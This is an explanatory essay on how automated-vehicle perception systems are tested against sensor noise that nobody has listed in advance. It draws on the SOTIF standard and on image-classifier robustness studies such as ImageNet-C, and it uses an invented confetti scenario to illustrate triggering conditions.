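# Testing machine perception against noise that cannot be specified in advance

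## What has to be tested, and what a triggering condition is

The perception system of an automated vehicle turns signals from cameras, laser scanners and radar into a description of the road: a car 40 metres ahead, a cyclist on the right, a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Much of this relies on machine learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples instead of writing rules for recognising a pedestrian. The model often copes with scenes that were not among those examples, but it can fail when something unfamiliar disturbs the signal. The manufacturer has to show before release that such failures will be rare enough. This is laborious but possible for rain, glare and blur, which have already been listed and can be tested. It is harder for disturbances that nobody has listed.

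### From the sensor to the brakes

In a camera, light passes through a lens and a colour filter onto a chip of light-sensitive pixels, and a processor turns the readings into an image. A LiDAR, or laser scanner, typically sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a point cloud, a set of points in space marking the surfaces the light hit. Radar uses radio waves and also measures the speed of objects. In their review of how these sensors fail, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) describe cameras as the richest source for recognising things but highly sensitive to light and weather. Fog and rain weaken and scatter the LiDAR beam. Radar is least affected by darkness and bad weather, but signals that bounce off several surfaces can produce ghost targets.

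The image or point cloud goes to a detector, usually a neural network, which outputs a list of objects with their type, position and size. Other software predicts where each object is going, a planner computes a path and a speed, and a controller operates the steering and brakes. The planner relies only on the list, so if a pedestrian is missing from it, the planner computes a path as if the road were clear.

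A detector can therefore go wrong in two basic ways: it can miss an object that is there (a false negative) or report an object that is not there (a false positive). According to *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), a false negative can lead to a collision because the car cannot brake fully before it reaches an obstacle, and a false positive can lead to emergency braking that the driver behind may not expect. Engineers cannot simply tune one error away, because a detector set to report objects on weaker evidence will miss fewer real objects but report more that are not there.

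How long an error lasts matters as much as whether it occurs. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that a single miss may do no harm because the car can brake harder afterwards, but it can't compensate this way if the miss persists while the car closes on an obstacle. They propose describing the danger as a pattern in time, such as the total time an obstacle goes undetected during an approach. The share of correct frames is a poor substitute because it doesn't reflect how the misses are spread over time. A detector that misses every twentieth frame scores the same as one that misses as many frames in a single unbroken run, though the unbroken run is far more likely to end in a crash.

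### Examples in place of a specification

Testing normally means comparing a component's behaviour with its specification. For a learned detector, engineers can write part of that specification. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, propose specifying the distance at which the detector must find pedestrians in a given scenario, how uncertain the result may be and how fast it must arrive. They also define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. But nobody can write down how this definition relates to pixels. A pedestrian may fill forty rows of the image or four hundred, wear a raincoat, push a pram or stand half hidden behind a van, and no rule covers every array of pixel values that should count as a pedestrian. Developers therefore use recordings in place of the missing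 part of the specification. People label the pedestrians in them, and training adjusts the model until its output matches the labels.

Czarnecki and Salay call training examples a necessarily partial set of situations, and they trace several sources of error to this. Labellers may interpret the definition differently, for instance on whether somebody standing astride a stationary bicycle is a rider. The collection may lack some situations or hold too few of them, and conditions on the road may differ from those in the recordings. A rule also differs in kind from a set of examples. The rule "Stop for any person in the road" covers a person in a carnival costume even if its author never thought of costumes, whereas a set of examples without costumes leaves that case open, and what the model does then depends on how training happened to shape it. Test data are another partial sample, so they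 do not close this gap.

### Noise, and a cloud of confetti

A *perturbation*, or noise, is any change in the sensor input that should not change the right answer. Glare, dust, rain and random pixel errors all qualify, since a pedestrian they obscure is still there. A *corruption* is a perturbation that testers produce artificially on an image or point cloud. Possenti and colleagues have published a toolkit with 94 routines for simulating sensor faults and disturbances, 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar. *Distribution shift* is a wider term for a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a model and the data that reach it in use. An unfamiliar perturbation causes such a shift, and so do things that are not noise, such as a new type of delivery robot or another country's road signs.

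Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing just after a street festival. A gust blows a cloud of paper confetti in front of the camera for two seconds while a woman crosses behind it. The detector's correct output is the same with or without the confetti, so the cloud is a perturbation. The detector may miss the woman because the confetti breaks up her outline, or it may report the cloud as a solid object. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 28 metres in those two seconds.

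The scene is invented, and blown leaves or packaging would illustrate the same point. Researchers have measured a similar disturbance, road spray. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) reports that a truck at 60 km/h can throw up enough water to weaken LiDAR signals by up to 20 decibels, and that a camera can stay blocked for up to four seconds during an overtaking manoeuvre. Detection algorithms for both sensors produced both basic errors, false positives and misses, as well as wrong object sizes. Because spray degraded the two sensors together, a second sensor does not guarantee detection when the first fails.

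### Broken parts and intact parts

In the confetti scene, the lens is clean, the pixels work and the software runs as its programmers intended. Because nothing has malfunctioned, the scene falls outside *functional safety*, the subject of the standard ISO 26262. That standard covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as damaged pixels, a laser diode that has lost power or a programming fault. It is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if every part worked as intended.

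A second standard, ISO 21448, covers the hazards that remain when every part works. It addresses the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. ISO (2022) gives examples of causes, including an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and notes that these are especially relevant to machine learning. A preliminary version from 2019 covered driver assistance at the two lowest levels of automation, and the 2022 edition extended the scope to all levels. The 2022 edition is still current, although the British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the identical national edition, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), as under review.

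It is not always clear which of the two standards applies. ISO concedes that one could interpret a functional insufficiency as a systematic fault. Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and environmental interference to ISO 21448, but they need a further category for combinations of the two. A slightly misaligned LiDAR in fog would be an example.

### How a condition becomes a trigger

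ISO 21448 defines terms for describing how a system can cause harm without malfunctioning. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions the system was designed for, such as roads, weather and speeds. A *scenario* describes a sequence of traffic and environmental circumstances over time, whereas a scene describes a single moment. A *functional insufficiency* is either a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that it doesn't cover, or a performance limit, such as a sensor's range. An insufficiency can exist for years without having any effect. A *triggering condition* is the specific condition of a scenario that activates the insufficiency, starting a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the detector's low accuracy,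 and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the error.

The confetti cloud in front of the woman activates a weakness in the detector, which fails to report a pedestrian. The planner therefore does not brake, which is the hazardous behaviour. Harm follows only if the woman is in the car's path and nobody prevents the collision in time, for instance by braking.

A triggering condition is usually a combination. Czarnecki and Kuwajima include both the missed object and whatever made it hard to detect. Confetti over an empty street cannot cause a missed pedestrian. Confetti in front of a pedestrian might cause the system to miss a pale coat but not a dark one, so a test with one coat covers only one combination.

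A condition is also a triggering condition only for a particular system. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises ISO's definitions as circular, because hazardous behaviour has to be explained through functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and both are already defined in terms of hazardous behaviour. The criticism is sound, and in practice it means that nobody can identify triggering conditions just by looking at a street. Engineers can list *potential* triggering conditions, ISO's term, and then find out how their system responds to them. A software update can make a condition triggering or stop it from being one.

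The ODD also does not settle which conditions belong on the list. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes a car on a highway in good weather, well inside its ODD, when glare exceeds the limits of its front camera. An ODD of dry urban streets in daylight includes the confetti cloud because nothing in it rules the cloud out.

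### The four areas of ISO 21448

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the designers know them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| Area | Requirement under ISO 21448 | The confetti cloud belongs here if |
|---|---|---|
| 1: known, not hazardous | None beyond showing that the system handles the scenario | the team has tested confetti and the detector copes |
| 2: known, hazardous | Evaluate the risk; change the function or restrict its use until the probability of hazardous behaviour is acceptable | a test has shown that the detector misses pedestrians behind confetti |
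| 3: unknown, hazardous | Explore and test until the remaining risk meets the acceptance criterion with sufficient confidence | the detector would miss them, and nobody has thought of confetti |
| 4: unknown, not hazardous | No search | nobody has thought of it, and the detector would cope |

Discovering a scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and repairing the system moves it from area 2 to area 1. The experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that area 3 is unlikely ever to be empty. ISO 21448 requires an argument that the risk left in area 3 is low enough, not that the area be empty. It also requires a process, in place before release, for monitoring vehicles in the field, because new hazards can come to light and traffic rules or surroundings can change.

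Counting scenarios cannot replace that argument. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it and not their risk, which also depends on how often each occurs and how severe the harm would be. Discovering a thousand rare situations may therefore remove less risk than discovering one common one. They also conclude that keeping the probability of known hazardous scenarios (area 2) below a target requires knowing that probability.

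### Known, unknown and missing frequencies

Engineers can estimate how often cars will face low sun, because astronomy gives the sun's position for every road and minute, and weather records give the share of clear days. Spray from a truck that cuts in closely is also a known condition, and researchers have measured its effects, but a manufacturer without suitable recordings from its own fleet doesn't know how often its cars will meet it or how dense it will be. A third kind of condition is one the team has never thought of, which might be confetti. Once someone lists confetti, it becomes the same kind of case as spray, because the team now knows about it but still doesn't know how often it will occur.

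Even a good frequency can mislead testers if they treat it as independent of the surrounding traffic, and ISO 21448 requires them to account for the dependence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that confetti is in the air during one minute of driving in 100,000 and a pedestrian is in the car's path during one minute in 1,000. If the two were independent, they would coincide in one minute in 100 million. But confetti tends to be thrown where there are crowds, so a pedestrian might be in the path during one in ten of the minutes with confetti. The two would then coincide in one minute in a million, which is 100 times as often.

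The usual terms for this difference in knowledge, risk and uncertainty, come from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Risk applies when calculation or past statistics give the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances. Uncertainty applies when nobody can form such a group, generally because the situation is largely unique.

In the vehicle standards, risk means the combination of the probability and severity of harm, which also presupposes a probability. Low sun is a risk in Knight's sense, but spray without fleet data is not. *Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin, 2021) illustrates Knightian uncertainty with a player who faces ten doors, each leading to a roulette wheel with different odds. Spray is roughly like this, since the player knows which numbers a wheel can show but not the odds. An unnamed condition is like a wheel whose numbers are also unknown.

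Area 3 therefore requires statistical evidence about conditions for which no statistics exist. One approach is to count hazardous behaviour instead of conditions. ISO's example is an endurance run of a set number of hours without any hazardous behaviour, whatever the cause. Knight allowed for something similar, observing that even true uncertainties show some tendency toward regularity when grouped by almost any common element. Any estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, depends on how far that regularity holds for failures whose causes nobody has listed, on roads that change from year to year.

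## Why training on one kind of noise does not protect against another

Training on one kind of noise usually helps against similar noise, but often does little against other kinds. Researchers have tested this since 2018, mostly with image classifiers, networks that name the main object in a photograph. If a detector could learn to ignore noise in general, one trained on rain, glare, blur and pixel errors would also cope with confetti, even if nobody had thought of it, and a gap in the list of conditions would matter less.

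### Sixteen objects, twelve distortions

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports the founding experiment. It gives the example of a person who has never been in a shower of confetti but can still recognise objects at a carnival parade. A self-driving car should be able to do the same.

The pictures came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 narrow categories, more than a hundred of them dog breeds. People say "dog" rather than "German shepherd", so the researchers grouped part of the collection into 16 everyday classes such as car, truck, bicycle, dog and bottle. Random guessing is right one time in 16, or 6.25%.

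The human observers saw each picture in a laboratory for 200 milliseconds. A patch of random noise then replaced it for another 200 milliseconds, and the observer clicked on one of the 16 classes. The short display was meant to make the comparison with the networks fair. Signals in the networks run only from input to output, but the brain also sends signals back to earlier stages, and the patch limits how much that feedback can help. Five or six people took part in most of the twelve experiments, and together they completed 82,880 trials.

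Each experiment used one distortion, usually at several strengths. The distortions included lower contrast, blur, rotation, changed colours and *uniform noise*, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed bounds. Three well-known networks trained only on ordinary photographs classified the same kinds of pictures as human observers. The networks matched the observers when only the colours changed. People did better on all the other distortions, narrowly for low contrast and by a wider margin for uniform noise, blur and rotation. The networks' mistakes also favoured certain classes. Under strong uniform noise, one network labelled almost every picture a bottle, while the human observers used all 16 classes about equally often.

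In the second part, Geirhos and colleagues trained new networks, all with the ResNet-50 design, and varied which distortions the training pictures contained. Networks trained on a single distortion beat the human observers on that distortion by a large margin. On other distortions, they sometimes did slightly better than a network without such training and sometimes worse. Every network trained without uniform noise scored close to chance on it, including the one trained on *salt-and-pepper noise*, which turns randomly chosen pixels pure black or pure white. The network trained on uniform noise also scored close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise. The team had no formal human data for salt-and-pepper noise, but the two kinds look much alike to the eye.

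Adding a second distortion to the training pictures helped little. Networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion improved somewhat, but they had also trained for twice as long, and Geirhos and colleagues suspect that this explains most of the gain. They then trained two networks on eight kinds of picture each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both reached high accuracy on all eight kinds but only about 11 to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Training on the other eight kinds therefore brought at most about an eighth as much improvement over guessing as training on the missing noise.

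The experiment shows that a network can handle eight kinds of noise well and still be close to guessing on a ninth, even though the same design can handle the ninth when trained on it. It doesn't show how often a pedestrian detector would fail in confetti, because the photographs were of single objects and the left-out noises were among the hardest in the set.

### What training minimises

The failure follows from what training computes. Engineers collect *n* pictures x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ. They choose a *loss*, a number that grows the further the network's answer is from the label, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ in small steps to reduce the average:

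average loss(θ) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

Here f(x; θ) is the answer that a network with parameters θ gives for picture x, and every term in the sum comes from a collected picture. If all the noisy pictures contain salt-and-pepper noise, training keeps any change in θ that reduces errors on them, even if it increases errors on pictures with uniform noise, because no term measures those errors. Testing on pictures from the same source doesn't reveal those errors either, because these pictures also lack uniform noise.

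Two simple filters show how a method that works against one kind of noise can fail against another. A network could handle salt-and-pepper noise by ignoring all pure black and pure white pixels and using their neighbours instead. This would do little against uniform noise, which shifts every pixel moderately and leaves few at the extremes. Against uniform noise, a network could average each pixel with its neighbours, since upward and downward shifts largely cancel. But one white pixel in a dark block of nine raises the block's average by up to a ninth of the whole brightness range, and heavy salt-and-pepper noise puts several such pixels in most blocks. Geirhos and colleagues did not establish that their networks had learned filters like these, but either filter would have lowered the training loss, and the loss would not have favoured a method that works against both kinds of noise.

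### A common test with fifteen corruptions

To compare networks more widely, researchers use ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 artificial corruptions at five strengths each. According to Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, there are three kinds of pixel noise, four of blur, three of weather and five digital changes such as heavy compression. The network must not have trained on any of the 15. For each corruption, testers add up the network's error rates at the five strengths and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick:

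corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ of the tested network) ÷ (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ of AlexNet)

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate allows for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. The average over all 15 corruptions is the *mean corruption error*, usually given as a percentage, and lower is better. A second measure, the relative corruption error, subtracts each network's error rate on the clean photographs before dividing. In an invented example, a network's error rate rises from 20% on clean pictures to 50% in fog, and AlexNet's rises from 45% to 75%. The corruption error is 50 ÷ 75, or 67%, but the relative error is 30 ÷ 30, or 100%, because fog adds 30 points to both networks' error rates. The new network does better in fog only because it was already better at recognising objects in clean pictures.

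An average can also hide where an improvement comes from. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, trained a ResNet-50 with speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor. The mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 68.3. Most of that drop came from the test's three kinds of pixel noise, where the error fell from 80–83 to 47–55. The error stayed at 66 for fog and 80 for zoom blur. A manufacturer who looked only at the mean would conclude that the network had become more robust and miss that it was no better in fog.

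In this case, training on one pixel noise did help against others, including impulse noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues found less transfer, but they had turned the pictures grey and cut the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, which left less to recognise. The two set-ups also differ in their classes and training. Training on one noise can evidently help against a similar one, but a tester can't assume that it will just because the two look alike.

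### Similarity, and a second set of corruptions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tried to predict which corruptions a given kind of *augmentation*, the practice of adding altered copies of the training pictures, will help with. A network trained on overlaid copies of pictures that had been shifted or rotated did much better on motion blur than one trained on clean pictures, although its training included no motion blur. It improved because several shifted copies laid over one another look like a blur. Training on colour changes gave no such benefit.

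To measure likeness, they fed pictures through a network trained without the alterations under study and recorded the activity in its last internal layer, with and without each alteration. They treated the average change in activity as a point in a high-dimensional space, where alterations with similar effects lie close together. They then measured the distance from each test corruption to the *nearest* alteration in the training set. Across 512 combinations of nine basic alterations, a smaller distance went with a lower error for most corruptions, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in a small-picture version of ImageNet-C. Brightness was an exception.

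They used the nearest alteration instead of the average because of another experiment, in which they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until there was almost no impulse noise in the mixture. A few examples are therefore enough, as long as somebody has thought to include them. In the case of the street festival, the main obstacle would be that nobody has collected any confetti pictures, rather than the cost of collecting thousands.

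If networks succeed on ImageNet-C because its corruptions resemble the altered images they were trained on, some of the published progress might be limited to its 15 corruptions. Mintun and colleagues therefore built a successor set, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"). They made 30 new corruptions, including ripples, checkerboards and sparkles, and kept the ten that differed most from the originals. They set the strengths so that a network with standard training would make about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C. The error rates below are for ResNet-50, and the gains are the differences from standard training.

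| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new set | Gain, ImageNet-C (points) | Gain, new set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment (alterations chosen by a search for accuracy on clean pictures) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (pixel noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (random mixtures of simple alterations) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
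| DeepAugment (distortions from a disturbed image-processing network) | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on the original set of corruptions. On the new set, Patch Gaussian lost almost all its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half. Broad augmentation probably works better on the new set because a wide range of alterations is more likely to include one that resembles the new corruption. Even the best combination helped unevenly, cutting the error on one regular wave pattern from 79% to 48%, but on dark sparkles only from 76.7% to 74.3%. Networks that owed their robustness to other methods showed no consistent drop on the new set, so it isn't simply harder.

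Mintun and colleagues also conclude that the sample in a robustness test is the set of *kinds* of corruption, so the 15 kinds in ImageNet-C are a very small sample, however many thousand photographs each is applied to. They recommend keeping some dissimilar kinds aside until the end, just as developers keep test pictures aside. A team that tunes its detector on ImageNet-C and then reports its score on ImageNet-C has in effect tested on its training data, even if it never trained on those exact corruptions.

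### Fine detail and texture

Similarity in a network's internal activity predicts whether training on one kind of noise will help against another, but it doesn't show which property of the picture matters. One explanation is that different kinds of noise affect different spatial frequencies. Any picture contains coarse patterns, such as the change from bright sky to dark road, and fine ones, such as the weave of a coat. Pixel noise mainly disturbs the fine patterns, while fog mainly reduces the contrast of the coarse ones. A network that relies on fine detail will do badly on pixel noise, and training on that noise will push it towards coarser patterns, which doesn't help against fog.

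The evidence comes from methods that alter this balance directly. Wang and colleagues describe one, RoHL, that smooths activity in a network's first layer. It makes networks more robust to fine-grained corruptions, and its mean corruption error of 47.9 is the lowest of the ResNet-50 methods the survey compares. Another method, JaFR, makes the output depend more on coarse patterns, which also helps against fine-grained corruptions but involves a trade-off with robustness to coarse ones. This is what we would expect from the frequency explanation. That explanation cannot be complete, however, because Mintun and colleagues point out that frequency can affect the error independently of likeness.

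Another explanation draws on a later argument by Geirhos and others that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects largely by texture, for example a cat by its fur, whereas people rely more on shape. Noise and blur damage texture before they damage outlines. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this reliance on texture with 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, which keep an object's shape but change its texture. A ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs of these classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix together, which scramble textures, reduced the error on renditions to 53.2%.

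That supports the texture explanation, but more than half of the renditions are still misclassified. The same team found a shift that neither explanation covers. They trained networks to recognise types of shop from North American street photographs and tested them on French ones. The error rate rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and the four kinds of augmentation they tried left it between 55.4% and 59.3%. The buildings themselves are different in France, so this shift is not noise in the sense used here. But a manufacturer can face both problems on the same day, and training against noise would address only one.

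### From artificial corruptions to real ones

The corruptions discussed so far are artificial, and some researchers had argued that methods such as augmentation do not significantly improve robustness to natural changes. To test this, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 photographs that were blurred when they were taken. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 58.7% of them. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled pictures reduced the error rate to 54.8%, using a larger network reduced it to 54.3%, and combining DeepAugment with AugMix reduced it to 51.7%.

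However, the combination reduced the error measure by only 7 points on real blur, compared with 20 points on artificial blur (from 65 to 45). Testers can use artificial corruptions to rank methods, but these figures suggest that they should not expect the same improvement on the road. The study also covered only blur, which ImageNet-C already includes in four forms. Mintun and colleagues offer a plausible way to settle the dispute by suggesting that artificial tests are informative only about real disturbances that resemble them.

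Wang and colleagues tested 35 network designs, from early ones to recent transformers, which weigh every part of a picture against every other part. Transformers ranked highest. Robustness improved steadily with size up to about 100 million parameters and very little after that. Within one family, going from 45 million to 60 million parameters brought no improvement (a mean corruption error of 56.7 against 57.0). Pretraining on very large collections gave mixed results. For one mid-sized transformer the largest collection worked best, but two large pretrained networks of another family did no better than a small one trained on a larger network's answers. The three remedies that Hendrycks and colleagues found useful therefore still work, though the benefit of size is limited.

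The survey also found that a more accurate network will not necessarily be unsure when it is wrong. On corrupted pictures, many newer designs made fewer errors than AlexNet, but their confidence scores matched their actual accuracy less well.

### Models trained on the web

The networks in these experiments learned from ImageNet or other collections assembled for image recognition. Large vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text, learn from far more material, much of it from the web. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models, current in late 2025, as object detectors on degraded road scenes. The scenes came from PeSOTIF, a set of 1,126 frames chosen because they are likely to cause perception failures, with rain, snow, airborne particles, difficult light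 and unusual objects such as overturned trucks. For comparison, the study also tested two specialised detectors, the widely used YOLOv5 and the newer RT-DETRv4.

None of the ten models was trained specially for the task. Zhou and colleagues drew a ruler along two edges of each picture to help the models give coordinates, and asked for a list of objects with their positions. They counted a detection as correct if the area shared by the reported box and the true box was at least half the area the two boxes covered together. On the whole set, Google's Gemini 3 had a higher *recall*, the share of real objects detected, than either specialised detector. When tighter boxes were also required, RT-DETRv4 scored slightly higher, with 0.420 against 0.407.

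The models ranked differently depending on the source of the degradation. In natural rain, snow and poor light, Gemini 3 had the highest recall, exceeding YOLOv5's by more than 25%. On real frames with disturbances added by hand, such as artificial glare, RT-DETRv4 had the highest recall and YOLOv5 the highest precision. One possible reason is that photographs of rain and snow are common on the web, unlike hand-made glare, but the study doesn't test this. It also has no clean version of each frame, so its scores don't separate the effect of the weather from the difficulty of the scene.

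Even with these limits, the result counts against the strictest reading of Geirhos and colleagues. A model without training for degraded traffic scenes can now match or beat specialised detectors on them. But most of the ten models did not. Only Gemini 3 beat RT-DETRv4 on the natural scenes, while Doubao and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat YOLOv5 but not the newer detector. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a model is robust just because it belongs to this class.

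These findings are less informative about vision-language-action models, which turn the camera picture into a path or a control command rather than a list of objects. Overlooking an object may or may not change the path, and a cloud of confetti may change it even if the model recognises every object correctly. A test of such a model would have to compare the paths it produces for the same scene with and without the disturbance.

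Before testing a model trained on pictures from the web, we need to know whether any corruption is still new to it. The web contains photographs of carnival parades, and the experiment with impulse noise suggests that a few examples can be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues met this problem early on. A network pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures misclassified only 24.2% of the artistic renditions, compared with 57.5% for the same design without that pretraining. But Instagram is full of artistic renditions, and without access to the pictures the team could not tell whether the network had coped with something new or had already seen it. Pretraining on a more controlled collection of about 14 million pictures hardly helped, reducing a ResNet-50's error rate from 63.9% to 62.8%.

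A good result on a familiar corruption is therefore no longer evidence of how a web-trained model will handle an unfamiliar one. Such a model still hasn't seen everything, because new materials, vehicles and lamps keep appearing after its training data end. Some disturbances are also specific to one product, such as the way a particular lens coating scatters the light of a particular headlamp. People don't post LiDAR point clouds online the way they post photographs. And training data that include confetti at a parade may still lack the combination that matters, a pedestrian in a pale coat behind confetti 28 metres ahead.

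### Does machine learning have a blind spot?

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) generalize from results like these in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*. They argue that machine learning largely overlooks Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can put probabilities on. They define robustness to it as the ability to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations nobody could have foreseen. They mainly criticize reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, but they extend much of the argument to training on labelled examples.

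Training a system to minimise its average loss assumes that it will operate in the same conditions as those in the training data. Researchers know that this is false and have relaxed the assumption in many ways, such as varying the training conditions at random. But someone still has to decide what to vary and by how much, so the engineer still has to deal with whatever was not foreseen. Optimisation can make this worse because it rewards a system for relying on the assumption. Similarly, an aeroplane that carries exactly enough fuel for its route is slightly cheaper to fly, but it has no reserve if something unexpected happens.

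Lehman and colleagues also do not accept that a network will simply generalise from what it knows. Their example is an unknown mushroom whose size and thickness lie between those of edible kinds. A network would probably classify it as edible, but a sensible person would leave it alone because it is unknown. Noticing that something is unknown is not enough, because the right response depends on the situation.

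They point to biological evolution as proof that more is possible. Zebra mussels reached the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the 1980s and thrived in waters that nothing had prepared them for. People who learned to drive in the United States manage to drive in Britain. They argue that evolution achieves this without predicting anything, by producing many different forms of life, of which the unsuccessful ones die out over time.

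A supporter of machine learning can reply that people and mussels had a very long training period. Geirhos and colleagues concede that human vision met many distortions during evolution and during each person's life, but add that many of the exact distortions in their laboratory were new to everyone. Mintun and colleagues' results weaken that answer, because they show that earlier exposure can help even if it didn't include the exact distortion. Anyone who has looked across a dark room has seen something like pixel noise, and anyone with wet glasses has seen something like blur. It is hard to decide whether people generalise better or have simply seen more, since nobody can search a person's past the way they can search a set of training pictures.

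People also fail, for instance in fog, partly because of physics. If hardly any light from a pedestrian reaches the eye, neither a brain nor a network can recover her outline. But people also miss information that is in the picture. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, networks trained on a distortion recognised objects that people could not. People's advantage was that they did tolerably well on nearly every distortion without preparation. Drivers in fog can also slow down when they notice that they can't see, but they don't always do so, and many crash as a result.

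The comparison with evolution has its own weakness. *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) notes that adaptations produced by natural selection can also be tuned to past challenges and fail when the environment changes. We hear about the zebra mussel because it survived, and not about the species that died in the same tanks. Evolution also produces robustness by eliminating the organisms that fail. A manufacturer copying this method would release many different detectors and keep those that did not cause a collision with a person.

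Machine learning has some means of coping with the unforeseen, and Lehman and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The best augmentation in Mintun and colleagues' test kept a gain of 9.4 points on corruptions chosen to be unlike those of the original benchmark. Wang and colleagues describe methods that adapt a network while it is in use, by recalculating the averages used to scale its internal signals. These methods work without identifying the disturbance, and they bring a ResNet-50's mean corruption error to between 62 and 65, compared with the 76.7 that Hendrycks and colleagues measured without them. But they require a batch of pictures from the new conditions, because one picture is not enough to calculate reliable averages, and a brief disturbance, such as a gust of confetti, may end before the batch is complete.

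All these methods make a detector more likely to cope with an unlisted disturbance, but the manufacturer can't use them to work out how likely, because that depends on how closely the disturbance resembles something in the training data. Another remedy is a margin that works whatever the cause, as the spare fuel does. A car that approaches the crossing at 25 km/h instead of 50 travels 14 metres during the two seconds of confetti instead of 28, and it needs less road to stop once the woman comes into view. But it has to be driving slowly before the gust arrives, or slow down as soon as it detects that the camera picture has become unreliable.

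## Listing the conditions that could cause a failure

Mintun and colleagues' experiment with impulse noise suggested that a few training pictures of a disturbance can be enough if somebody thinks to include them. Testers also have to think of a disturbance before they can test for it. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how they combine a triggering condition with a driving situation, such as approaching a crossing, to create a test scenario. If confetti is not on the list of conditions, nobody tests the detector on it.

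ISO 21448 requires developers to search systematically for insufficiencies in the system and identify the conditions that trigger them, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). The standard also includes a taxonomy of conditions to start from. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* describes a database, based partly on this taxonomy, for a robot vehicle that brakes for obstacles. The database branches from environmental conditions to weather, then to rain, snow and fog, each divided into light, medium and heavy. A tree like this is quick to use, but it contains only what its builders already knew. Researchers have tried using guide words, ontologies and grids of noise factors to help engineers think of further conditions.

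### Guide words

A *hazard and operability analysis* (HAZOP) is a procedure for making a team imagine deviations. The chemical industry developed it in the early 1970s, and *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) illustrates it with a valve. The team combines an item (the valve), a parameter (the flow) and a guide word ("too much"), discusses what too much flow through the valve would mean for the plant, and then moves on to the next guide word.

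*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applies the HAZOP procedure to computer vision. It describes seeing as a flow of information, carried by light from the scene to the camera and by digital data from the camera to the algorithm. A hazard is anything that causes a loss of information along the way. The paper divides the flow into seven *locations*: the light sources, the medium (usually air), the single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. 52 parameters describe these locations, such as the intensity of a light source or the texture of an object. The paper uses 17 guide words. Seven are standard in every HAZOP, including "no", "more", "less", "as well as" and "other than". The other ten were added to cover space and time, such as "close", "spatial periodic" and "faster".

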